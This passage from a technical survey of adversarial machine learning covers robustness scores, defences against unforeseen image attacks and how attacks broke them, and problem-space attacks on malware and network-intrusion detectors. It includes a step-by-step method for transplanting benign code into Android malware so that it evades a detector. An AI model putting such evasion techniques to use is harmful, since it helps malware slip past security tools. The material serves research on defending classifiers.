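Carlini and colleagues also recorded how far the best agent got with the 51 real defences. It made 31 run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. Sometimes the agent computed a useless gradient without detecting the problem, a mistake human testers had been making since at least 2018. Other failures had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept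 calling functions missing from that version.

AI agents have improved much since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do now. If agents become good at this task, testing a defence with a fresh adaptive attack could become routine. In the 2025 experiments, this cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence may still work in its best form even if the implementation in their collection is broken, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. Every attack also has to stay within a norm limit, so even a perfect agent would only search a known perturbation set more thoroughly.

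### CLEVER, a score without an attack

The results of all these tests depend on both the classifier's robustness and the attacker's skill. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that involves no attack. It estimates the minimal perturbation, the size of the smallest change to a given image that alters the classifier's label. (Size is a much less useful measure when the input is a program.) A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, and a certificate gives a proven lower bound, the certified radius. CLEVER estimates a lower bound but does not prove it.

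The idea is that a score can only fall as fast as its steepest slope allows. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for its chosen class minus its score for some rival class j. The label cannot change to j until g reaches zero. If g is 2 at the original image and its slope nearby never exceeds 4, the attacker has to move the image by at least 2/4, or 0.5. In general, no change δ smaller than the following bound can turn the label into j:

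$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p < \frac{g(x_0)}{L}, \qquad L = \max_{x \in B(x_0, R)} \lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

Here x₀ is the original image and B(x₀, R) contains all images within distance R of it. The bound applies to changes no larger than R. It holds for every attack algorithm, but someone has to find L, and an exhaustive search is hopeless when an image has 3,072 numbers, let alone the 150,528 of a typical photograph in ImageNet, a large collection used to test classifiers. Weng and colleagues therefore estimate it:

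1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R of the image. (They set R to 5.)
2. Compute the size of the gradient of g at each point, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, predicts that the maxima of many samples follow one of three types of distribution, and this type has a finite upper end. That upper end is the estimate of L.
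5. Divide g(x₀) by the estimate. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

Repeating the procedure for each rival class and taking the lowest score covers every possible wrong label. With these settings, each rival class requires 512,000 gradients per image.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average score was 0.072 in the L2 norm, and a strong attack needed an average change of 0.195. If the scores are right, the true minimum lies between the two. Defensive distillation raised the score to 0.130 and the attack's average change to 0.285. Weng and colleagues took this as a sign that distillation had made the network more robust. But both figures depend on gradients, so both could be too high if distillation masks gradients.

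Attacks can also show that an individual score is not a lower bound, by succeeding with a smaller change than the score. On two ImageNet networks this happened for at most 4% of images. On a third, Inception-v3, it happened for up to 25%, though the successful change was usually only slightly smaller than the score. All of these failures were in the L2 norm. They are only the errors that two attacks exposed, so the true error rate could be higher.

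Goodfellow's more fundamental objection was that CLEVER can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. Suppose a fragile network is given a first step that rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels. Digital images normally have only 256 levels anyway, so the network behaves as before and is just as fragile. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and random points almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER would find a gradient of zero at every sampled point and rate the network as extremely robust. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, but it allows very steep ramps, which could replace the jumps and which random sampling would still miss. Rounding errors inside the computer can have a similar effect unintentionally, and the score does not show when this has happened.

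*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) responds with the technique that had defeated thermometer encoding, which replaces a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This works if the tester knows which step to replace, and Goodfellow had already conceded that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. The tester therefore has to study each defence for hidden gradient masking, much as the designer of an adaptive attack does, which removes much of the score's appeal. CLEVER is also agnostic only about the search algorithm, not the perturbation set.

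### Attacks of a different kind

To test defences against unknown perturbation sets more directly, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, invented new attacks and asked defenders not to train on them. One attack changes the image in the compressed form used by JPEG files. The others add fog, snow or Gabor noise (a pattern of stripes) and use gradients to search for the most damaging version. The resulting snow is lighter than heavy random snowfall but fools classifiers more often. They also included two existing types of attack, one that warps the image and one that limits the total size of the changes to its values (the L1 norm).

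It is hard to compare a classifier's resistance to fog with its resistance to warping, because the sizes of the two attacks are in different units. Kang and colleagues therefore compare the classifier with networks that trained on the attack in question. For an attack A and a classifier M, the Unforeseen Attack Robustness is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

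Acc is the accuracy of M under attack A at size ε_k. ATA is the best accuracy a standard network achieves at that size after adversarial training against A. A score of 100 means that M, without training against A, does as well against it as a network that was trained against it.

The six sizes matter, because almost any classifier resists a weak enough attack. In one case, a network trained on L2 changes seemed to resist small amounts of warping well, but failed when the warping increased. Kang and colleagues calibrated the sizes for each attack as follows:

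1. The smallest candidate is the largest size that barely troubles a network trained on the attack. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes from ImageNet, its accuracy had to stay within 3 points of 87%, about what an ordinary network scores on unaltered images.
2. The largest candidate is the smallest size that pushes the trained network below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
3. Between these two, each candidate is twice the size of the one before.
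4. From the candidates, they chose the six at which the trained networks' accuracies came closest to those for the L-infinity attack.

All the networks in the table have the same design. The L-infinity limits are in colour steps out of 255, and the last column is the mean score over the six unforeseen attacks.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | UAR, L-infinity attack | Mean UAR, six unforeseen attacks |
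|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity (limit 16) and L2 (limit 4,800) | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the L-infinity limit from 4 to 32 made the network better against the attack it had trained on and worse against the other six. Someone who ran only the usual L-infinity test would have picked the wrong network. Training on two attacks at once took twice as much computing as L2 training and gained almost nothing.

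Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. This seems a bit harsh, because a rise from 14.0 to 50.7 is substantial, and L2 training helped a good deal against every attack except fog, including some that look nothing like an L2 change. Still, the best networks were only about half as robust as networks trained against the attack being tested. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images and uses no adversarial examples, raised the mean score of another network from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images.

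A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* includes nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and uses a different measure, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy. Its conclusion is also more hopeful. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, a summary on the website of the German research centre CISPA, mentions a wide range of techniques that improve robustness to such attacks.

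Testing a defence against more attacks gives a better sample, but nobody knows how well that sample represents the attacks people will think of next. Defenders can also use a public benchmark's attacks to develop their defences, and those attacks are then no longer unforeseen.

### Average and worst case

Average accuracy over several attacks can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a classifier withstands fog on 60% of images and snow on 60%. Its average is 60%, but an attacker can choose whichever works better on each image. The classifier would then still get nearly 60% right if the two attacks fail on mostly the same images, but could get as few as 20% right if they fail on mostly different ones.

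Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, report union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right under every attack tested. AutoAttack applies the same rule to four algorithms within one perturbation set, whereas Dai and colleagues apply it across different sets, such as L2 changes, small distortions of shape and shifts of colour. Adding attacks can lower union accuracy but never raise it, so a score means little unless the attacks are listed. Citing tests from 2023, Dai and colleagues say that even defences designed for unforeseen attacks do not reach high robustness across attacks.

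The continual adaptive robustness framework also adds time to the measurement. Defenders learn of new attacks one after another and may update the classifier. They set a strict limit and a looser limit on the worst-case loss over all attacks known so far. When a new attack appears, the loss may rise to the looser limit for a set grace period, after which it must be back under the strict one. Defenders can test whether a classifier meets these requirements, at least for attacks that have already appeared, by measuring how badly it did when each attack was new and how long it took to recover.

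## How well do attack-agnostic defences work in vision?

Some defences against unknown attacks alter or inspect the image without changing the classifier. Others train the classifier differently, in the hope that resistance to one kind of adversarial change will carry over to other kinds. Defences that work on the image usually need less compute and often did better in their designers' tests, but attacks adapted to the defence have weakened them much more.

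### Feature squeezing

An image classifier receives more detail than it needs. A photograph of a truck is still recognisable with 32 levels per colour instead of 256, and the extra detail gives an attacker room to hide changes. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed removing some of the detail and checking whether the prediction changes:

1. Classify the image as it arrived, which gives a probability for each class.
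2. Make squeezed copies of it. One copy has fewer colour levels, for instance, and another is slightly blurred.
3. Classify each copy, and add up the differences between its probabilities and the original ones. The total lies between 0 and 2.
4. Flag the image as adversarial if the largest total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the classifier gives the original image a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, but gives a blurred copy 20% and 80%. Each probability changes by 0.7, for a total change of 1.4. This exceeds the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector flags the image.

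Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of them. This makes the defence attack-agnostic by Rosenberg and colleagues' definition. But they tried several combinations of squeezers and kept the one that did best against the eleven attacks in their tests, so those attacks were not really unforeseen.

The chosen detectors caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. Results varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of examples from the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model, but only 21% of those from a simple one-step gradient attack. Xu and colleagues suspected that this was because squeezing removes small changes but leaves larger ones.

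If so, an attacker only has to make larger changes. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, did this with standard attacks that were not adapted to the detector. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for how far the wrong class's score must exceed all the others. A higher setting produces a larger change and a more confident mistake, which is more likely to survive squeezing. Using a closely related attack, Sharma and Chen got past the CIFAR-10 detector on 46% of images at the setting used in the original tests and on all 100 images at a setting seven times higher.

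A repeated gradient attack also succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. Its largest change to any colour value averaged 0.07, or about 18/255. This is more than twice the usual limit of 8/255, so the result doesn't show that feature squeezing fails within that limit. But Sharma and Chen judged that the altered photographs had little visible distortion, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within the limit.

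Other attackers targeted the detector directly. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three defences that each combined several components. One was a version of feature squeezing. Their attack on it looks for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the predictions for the squeezed copies close to the prediction for the unsqueezed input. It succeeded every time. The other two defences also failed, and He and colleagues concluded that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one.

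Xu and colleagues ran the same attack on their final detector for handwritten digits, which had a threshold about a hundred times lower. The attack succeeded on 68% of images, but they objected that it could change pixels without limit and often left the digit unrecognisable. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack that searched within the limit from the start would probably have done better.

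Randomising how colours were rounded reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who planned for three possible rounding rules at once raised it to 46.5%, but with larger changes to the images.

### Projection onto normal images

Squeezing removes the same kind of detail from every image. A more selective defence learns what normal images look like and replaces each input with a similar image that fits that pattern. MagNet, a defence from 2017, does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained only on ordinary images, so adversarial changes tend to disappear in the reconstruction.

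Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with their own detector, feature squeezing, at equal false-positive rates. On handwritten digits, MagNet detected 96% of successful adversarial examples and feature squeezing detected 79%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, MagNet detected 50% and feature squeezing 62%. One likely reason for the drop is that digits are much easier to model than photographs. Xu and colleagues also noted that an attacker can compute gradients through the whole of MagNet, which leaves it open to ordinary white-box attacks.

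Defense-GAN uses a generator G instead, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. For each input x, it searches for the numbers that produce the closest match,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2,$$

and classifies G(z*) in place of x. This only helps if the generator cannot itself produce images that fool the classifier. It must also be able to produce a good match for every ordinary image, or accuracy suffers. Rosenberg and colleagues' sequence-GAN applies the same idea to malware.

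Diffusion purification is a newer version. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. The defence adds enough random noise to the input image to mask the adversarial change, uses the model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. Too little noise leaves some of the adversarial change in place, and too much destroys the image.

This defence is hard to test because it combines randomness with a very long chain of computations, two causes of gradient masking. Early tests suggested high robustness. Later tests, which computed gradients through the full chain and averaged them over many random draws, showed much less.

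### A detector with a secret key

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for disagreement between two representations of an image. The first is the features inside an ordinary neural network. To make the second, the detector scales each colour value to a whole number and rounds it up or down to a neighbouring prime, depending on a secret bit for that position. For example, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

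An attack has to move the image a long way in the network's features to change the label, but the rounded image stays close to the original. The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours in each representation and measures how much the two neighbourhoods differ in shape and in the labels they contain. A simple classifier then uses six of these measurements to decide whether the image is adversarial.

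On CIFAR-10, the detector distinguished adversarial images from ordinary ones with over 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 attacks, and with 85.7% accuracy for the other, blurring. Kaul and colleagues ran older detectors on the same attacks. One of them, feature squeezing, reached 82.7% against AutoAttack but only 50% to 54% against five attacks, including blurring, rotation and changes to single pixels. That is about what guessing would achieve if half the images were adversarial, so feature squeezing did not generalise even to attackers who were unaware of it.

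The attackers in that comparison did not know about the new detector either. In a separate test, the attacker knew the detector's design and tried to reduce the disagreement between the two representations, but did not have the secret bits. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%. This is a more serious test than many detectors have had, but the designers ran it themselves, and designers' own adaptive attacks have a poor record of finding weaknesses. An attacker who obtained a copy of the detector would presumably get the bits too. The proofs mentioned in the title depend on assumptions about how adversarial changes move the network's features.

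### Training on several attacks at once

The most direct way to cover more attacks is to include them in adversarial training. In 2025, Dai and colleagues compared three methods on CIFAR-10 with four attacks: changes within an L2 limit, changes within an L-infinity limit, warping and recolouring. The first method averages the loss over all four attacks. The second trains on whichever attack produces the highest loss on each image. The third picks one attack at random for each batch, which takes much less compute.

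All three methods averaged about 54% accuracy across the attacks. Training on the worst attack produced a model that classified 37.4% of images correctly under all four attacks, compared with 30.4% for averaging and 30.8% for random choice. But it took 61 hours, compared with 13 for random choice.

*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) describes a related method for norm-limited attacks, which chooses among L1, L2 and L-infinity at every step of the training attack. The paper notes that robustness to all three norms doesn't carry over to other kinds of faint change, such as warping. These methods are attack-specific because they are designed to protect only against a chosen list of attacks.

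### Perceptual adversarial training

A defender can choose one perturbation set broad enough to contain many attacks instead of listing them individually. Perceptual adversarial training, introduced in 2021, is meant to cover every change that people would barely notice. It measures the size of a change with LPIPS, a distance designed to approximate human perception. LPIPS passes the original and altered images through a trained network and measures the distance between the normalised outputs of its internal layers. The training is otherwise standard adversarial training, with a limit on LPIPS instead of a norm.

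The size of this limit greatly affects the results. Dai and colleagues reported in 2022 that a CIFAR-10 network trained at an LPIPS limit of 0.5 labelled 86.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 2.1% under the worst of four attacks (L2, L-infinity, warping and recolouring). At a limit of 1, the figures were 71.6% and 27.8%. That is a large gain in robustness for a network that trained on none of the four attacks, though its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 15 points.

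Two findings weaken the claim to general robustness. Dai and colleagues pointed out that the LPIPS set contains much of the other attacks' perturbation sets, so training had already partly covered the test attacks. The network's accuracy also fell to 9.8% against a strong attack that used LPIPS itself, even though the attack's limit was half the one used in training.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban doubted that LPIPS was responsible for the gains. The internal layers of an image classifier respond mainly to the object in the picture, so LPIPS barely registers changes to the background, and the training attack tends to concentrate its changes there. They replaced LPIPS with plain L2 distance but kept another feature of perceptual training, a penalty in place of a strict limit. The training attack looks for

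$$\max_\delta \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda \lVert\delta\rVert_2,$$

where λ sets how heavily size counts. The penalty starts low and rises over the course of the attack, on the same schedule for every image. Images that the network classifies confidently therefore get larger changes than images it already gets wrong. Average accuracy against unseen attacks was 5.9% higher than that of the best earlier methods on CIFAR-10, and 3.2% higher on ImageNet-100. If a simple distance works at least as well as one built to imitate perception, nobody yet knows which perturbation set a defender should train on.

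### Variation regularisation

Variation regularisation starts from one perturbation set S and tries to make robustness spread beyond it. It builds on the bound of Dai and colleagues, which limits the extra loss under an unforeseen attacker by how far the features h can move within the attacker's set T. They call this average distance the variation, V(h, T). The function that links it to V(h, S), which the defender can measure, is an expansion function s. It starts at zero, increases, and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor under consideration. If such a function exists, the bound becomes

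$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\, s\big(V(h, S)\big),$$

with ρ and σ as before. In words, if known attacks can barely move the features, unknown ones cannot raise the loss by much. The defender can use this without knowing s, because s increases, so reducing the variation over S always lowers the bound. Training therefore adds a penalty to the usual adversarial loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x'') \rVert_2\Big].$$

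An expansion function does not always exist. If a defender trains only on unaltered images, the set S contains only the image itself, so the variation over S is zero for every network and gives no information about the variation over T. Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists for certain linear feature extractors when both sets use norm limits. For neural networks they had only measurements. In 315 saved versions of networks trained on each of two norms, the variation over a larger norm-based set always stayed below a straight line with a fairly gentle slope. This is encouraging for norm limits but is not evidence about fog or warping.

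The bound also covers only the difference between two losses, so both can be high. For example, a network that gives every image the same score has no variation but is useless against both known and unknown attacks. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

In the experiments, the penalty improved worst-case accuracy, which was very low without it. A CIFAR-10 network trained at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 got 2.5% of images right under the worst of four attacks, two of which were norm attacks outside the set used in training. With the penalty it got 12.6% right, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. Adding the penalty to perceptual training at the smaller limit raised worst-case accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 1.5 points. Most of this gain came from better accuracy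 under the warping attack, which rose from 5.8% to 44.9%. Accuracy under the L2 and L-infinity attacks fell by about 7 points each.

### Updating the classifier as attacks appear

If training cannot prepare a classifier for every attack, the defender can update it whenever somebody finds a new one. Continual robust training, which Dai and colleagues presented in 2025, does this without retraining from scratch. The defender first trains the classifier against one known attack. When a new attack appears, the defender briefly trains it further against all the known attacks, more often using those that still do the most damage.

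Training a network on a new attack can make it less robust to earlier ones. In one test, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under an L2 attack dropped from 69.7% to 45.5% after further training on warping alone. Dai and colleagues reduced this drop with a penalty, similar to variation regularisation, on how far an attack can move the network's scores from those for the unaltered image. With the penalty, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. Their theory also drops the assumption that the new attack's perturbation set contains the old one.

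The next table follows one network, trained with the penalty, through three updates. Each figure is the percentage of images it labelled correctly.

| Attacks known to the defender | L2 | Warping | L-infinity | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| L2, warping | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 15.3 |
| L2, warping, L-infinity | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.5 |
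| All four | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

The most impressive result is in the first row, where a network trained only on L2 changes still classified 31.3% of images correctly under all four attacks. Without the penalty, the figure was 1.2%. The second row shows that fixing one weakness can make another worse. Training the network to resist warping more than halved its accuracy against the L-infinity attack, which the defender did not yet know about. After all three updates, worst-case accuracy was less than 4 percentage points higher than at the start.

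The penalty made less difference against attacks that the defender already knew. An unpenalised network that used the worst known attack for each image in its updates ended at 36.0% accuracy under all four attacks, slightly better than the penalised network's 34.9%, after almost the same total training time. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 4 points lower. The penalty therefore seems to help mainly before a defender learns of an attack. Continual training was much faster than retraining from scratch on CIFAR-10, but retraining gave better results on two other image datasets.

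### Unknown strengths and better starting points

Even within a single norm, robustness at one perturbation limit carries over poorly to others. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks at different L-infinity limits. The network trained at 1/255 had 93.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 20.5% under attack at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 had 84.1% and 43.1% accuracy on the same two tests.

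They then built a single network that takes the attack's strength as an extra input and adjusts its internal features accordingly. It reached 93.9% on unaltered images and 45.2% at 8/255, better than the 8/255 specialist on both. But these figures assume that the input matches the strength of each attack, which a defender would not usually know. With the input set to no attack, the network got only 11.7% right at 8/255. A cautious defender could always set the input to 8/255, which gives 87.4% on unaltered images and the same 45.2% under attack. This is still an improvement over the specialist, though a smaller one. The network did worse than the specialist on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, where a larger version reached only 21.8% at 8/255, against the specialist's 39.6%.

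The choice of pre-trained network also matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pre-trained networks on six small image datasets, using two kinds of adversarial training and three ways of adapting each network. All training used L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The tests used unaltered images, three norm attacks and common corruptions such as blur and snow.

Convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image for local patterns, often beat the newer attention-based ones. The best, a large convolutional network pre-trained on a broad set of labelled photographs, averaged about 66% accuracy over all the collections and tests. A loss that penalises differences between predictions for altered and unaltered images generally worked better than plain adversarial training, which fits the results for regularisation. However, nobody optimised the blur and snow to fool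 the network, so the tests cover a narrower range of attackers than the word "generalization" might suggest.

### What vision has achieved

Defences against a single known perturbation set have improved considerably, as the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017 shows. Some defences also come with proofs of robustness to any perturbation within a norm limit, such as randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common label.

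Vision defences still do poorly against an attacker who can choose among several unforeseen attacks. Dai and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks trained on a single attack and tested them against twelve, including snow, warping, stripes and a kaleidoscope effect. A network adversarially trained at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 got 51.0% of images right under that attack and averaged 48.7% over the twelve, but it classified only 1.3% of images correctly under all twelve. The best result with any form of regularisation was 8.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 7.5 percentage points. Larger networks might do better.

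## What must an altered program or network flow still satisfy?

Altered malware must still do its job, and the attacker has to make the change in the file itself, not just in the list of numbers that a detector computes from it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what such an attack involves. They distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as working programs, from the feature space, which contains their numerical descriptions. An attack in the problem space has to meet four conditions:

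- It can use only the transformations available to the attacker, who may be able to add code to an app automatically but not remove any.
- It must preserve the semantics that matter, so altered ransomware must still encrypt files.
- The result must be plausible, which means that it looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- The alteration must survive preprocessing, such as the compression of an image or the removal of code that never runs.

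Write z for the original program, T for a sequence of transformations, φ for the step that turns a program into features, and g for the detector's score. The attacker then looks for

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; g\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) \quad \text{subject to } T(z) \text{ meeting the last three conditions},$$

where 𝒯 contains the available transformations. Unlike the search that Biggio and colleagues wrote down, this one has no limit on distance.

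Earlier attacks on malware detectors often failed to meet one of the conditions. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, one attack added permissions that the Android app never used, so a tool that strips unused permissions would undo it. Another inserted API calls that do nothing, such as reading zero bytes from a file, and a defender could filter out these calls. A third broke most of the apps it changed.

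### Why nobody can check equivalence in general

No program can check the second condition in every case. For any program P, we can build a variant of some malware that silently runs P to the end before starting its malicious work. The variant does the same damage as the original if P finishes, and none if P runs forever. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

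Attackers don't need a perfect checker, because they can run the altered program and see whether it still works. Pierazzi and colleagues' formal definition therefore requires the altered program to pass the same tests as the original, rather than to be equivalent to it. However, tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a program may behave differently depending on its input, so the alteration has to work with whatever input the malware receives on the victim's machine. It is safer to make only changes that are harmless by construction, such as adding bytes that the program never reads.

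Undecidability is a bigger problem for a defender who wants to train against every behaviour-preserving change (the set McFadden and colleagues call Δ(x)) than for an attacker, who only has to find one such change that fools the detector.

### From numbers back to a program

An attacker can compute which change to the features would fool a detector, but then has to find a program with the changed features. This is called the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it is hard because the step from a program to its features usually has no gradient and cannot be reversed. The problem hardly arises for images, because the attacker can set each pixel independently and follow the gradient back to the pixels.

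The invented Android app described earlier has a score of 2.1, against a threshold of 1.0. Its request for permission to send text messages has a weight of 1.1, so changing that entry from 1 to 0 would lower the score to 1.0, which no longer exceeds the threshold. In the feature space, this is a successful attack with a single change. But Android does not let an app silently send texts without the permission, so no working version of this malware has those features. Some combinations of features do not correspond to any file at all. For instance, the counts of each byte value in a file must add up to the file's size, so raising one count requires changing either another count or the size.

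Adding code causes a different difficulty. The attacker's original plan was to add three harmless features, which would lower the score to 0.9. Suppose that one of them, the component common in legitimate software, only works if the app also asks for the phone's location, and that this request has a weight of 0.3. The finished app then scores 1.2, and the detector flags it. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features and write the result as

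$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where x is the original feature vector, δ the intended change and η the side effects. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and the same piece of code may have different ones in different programs.

They also arise when the attacker adds only text. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of features that record the proportion of each byte value. If 300 of 1,000 bytes are zeros, appending 500 copies of the letter A lowers the proportion of zeros from 30% to 20%, although every zero is still there.

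Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack, which alters the real object, is possible only if some change to the object's features fools the classifier while staying within the limits that real objects impose. They also proved that such a change is sufficient if the attacker has a valid way to alter the object to produce any feature change within those limits. This is roughly true of images but generally not of programs, so a successful attack on the features doesn't prove that anyone could build the corresponding malware.

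### Transplanting code into malware

Attackers can often get round these difficulties, as Pierazzi and colleagues showed with an attack on Drebin:

1. Take the 500 features that Drebin associates most strongly with benign apps. For each one, cut up to five pieces of code that contain it out of real benign apps, along with everything that the code needs to work.
2. Insert each piece into a minimal app and record all the features that it adds, including side effects. Discard any piece whose features raise the score overall.
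3. For a given malicious app, choose the pieces that lower its score the most, until the predicted score is low enough. Skip any piece that would add a permission Android classes as dangerous, or more than one new permission of any kind.
4. Insert the chosen pieces behind a condition that is always false, so that the new code never runs. Write the condition so that an analysis tool cannot easily work this out.

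The attack succeeded on every app that Drebin had detected, except those on which the transplanting software crashed. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds. The attack also succeeded every time against Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin with more evenly spread weights. Those weights forced the attacker to add more features, but the finished apps had much the same overall statistics as those made to fool Drebin. Counting changed features had therefore made Sec-SVM look more robust than it was.

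### How program features differ from pixels

Rosenberg and colleagues' survey lists several reasons why methods designed for images do not carry over to programs. One is that many security features are discrete. A pixel can be made slightly darker, but a call to WriteFile, the Windows function that writes data to a file, cannot be changed slightly. Replacing it with ReadFile changes the operation but not the kind of object, while replacing it with RegSetValueEx keeps a similar operation but applies it to the Windows registry, a database of settings. Neither is obviously the smaller change. Following a gradient might mean moving an entry from 0 to 0.2, but an app cannot make a fifth of a request.

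Programs also vary in length, so the attacker has to account for how the detector cuts or pads each file. Inserting a byte near the beginning shifts everything after it.

A security classifier often combines several types of feature, and a change of 1 means something different for each type. For example, a phishing detector may use the web address and properties of the server, and a malware detector may use header fields and a measure of how random the bytes look.

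Some features are much harder to change than others, and the difficulty depends on the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues note that ready-made tools can add sections to a Windows program, but removing an imported function requires the source code. Criminals who rent their malware may not have it. Nobody has a numerical scale for this difficulty, which makes a detector's robustness harder to measure.

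### Packing

Some transformations, such as packing, change almost every feature at once. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores the original in memory when the program runs. The program's behaviour stays the same, but a detector that examines the file without running it can analyse little more than the unpacking routine and a block of random-looking data. Features such as text strings and imported functions then reflect the packer more than the malware.

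A detector that records behaviour has a better chance of catching packed malware, because the malware must unpack itself before it can act. Gimenez and colleagues add that behavioural analysis takes more time and equipment, and that malware can check whether it is being monitored and, if so, avoid doing anything malicious.

Packing preserves a program's behaviour but may fail the plausibility condition, because antivirus companies often classify a file as malicious simply for being packed. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided it for this reason.

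### Unreachable points and unlimited changes

The perturbation set for an image is usually a small region around the original, and every point in it is a valid image. For a program, Gimenez and colleagues define the set as everything the attacker can reach by applying their transformations any number of times. This set excludes much of the feature space but can extend very far from the original.

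A limit on the number of changed features is therefore both too loose and too strict. Suppose a defender assumes that the attacker can change at most ten features of the Android app. This limit allows removing the permission to send texts, which would stop the malware from working. It rules out adding a thousand harmless strings, which is easy and, as Rosenberg and colleagues observe, no more visible to the user than adding a few. Gimenez and colleagues say that attackers can alter almost any feature used in static analysis by bloating the file. Adding features is usually much easier than removing them, though, which is why monotonic detectors are designed so that their scores never fall when a feature's value increases.

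### Network flows

Many of the statistics that describe a flow (one exchange of packets between two machines) are calculated from the same few measurements. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) gives the formulas for a widely used dataset. For example, packets per second is the number of packets divided by the flow's duration.

Suppose an attacker sends 10 packets over 2 seconds, a rate of 5 per second, and wants the detector to receive a rate of 4. If only the rate changed, the features would describe a flow that cannot exist. The attacker could spread the same packets over 2.5 seconds, but then the average gap between them rises from 0.22 to 0.28 seconds and the number of bytes per second falls by a fifth. *NetDiffuser* (2026) points out that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the gaps are all calculated from the same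 intervals, so delaying one packet may change all three.

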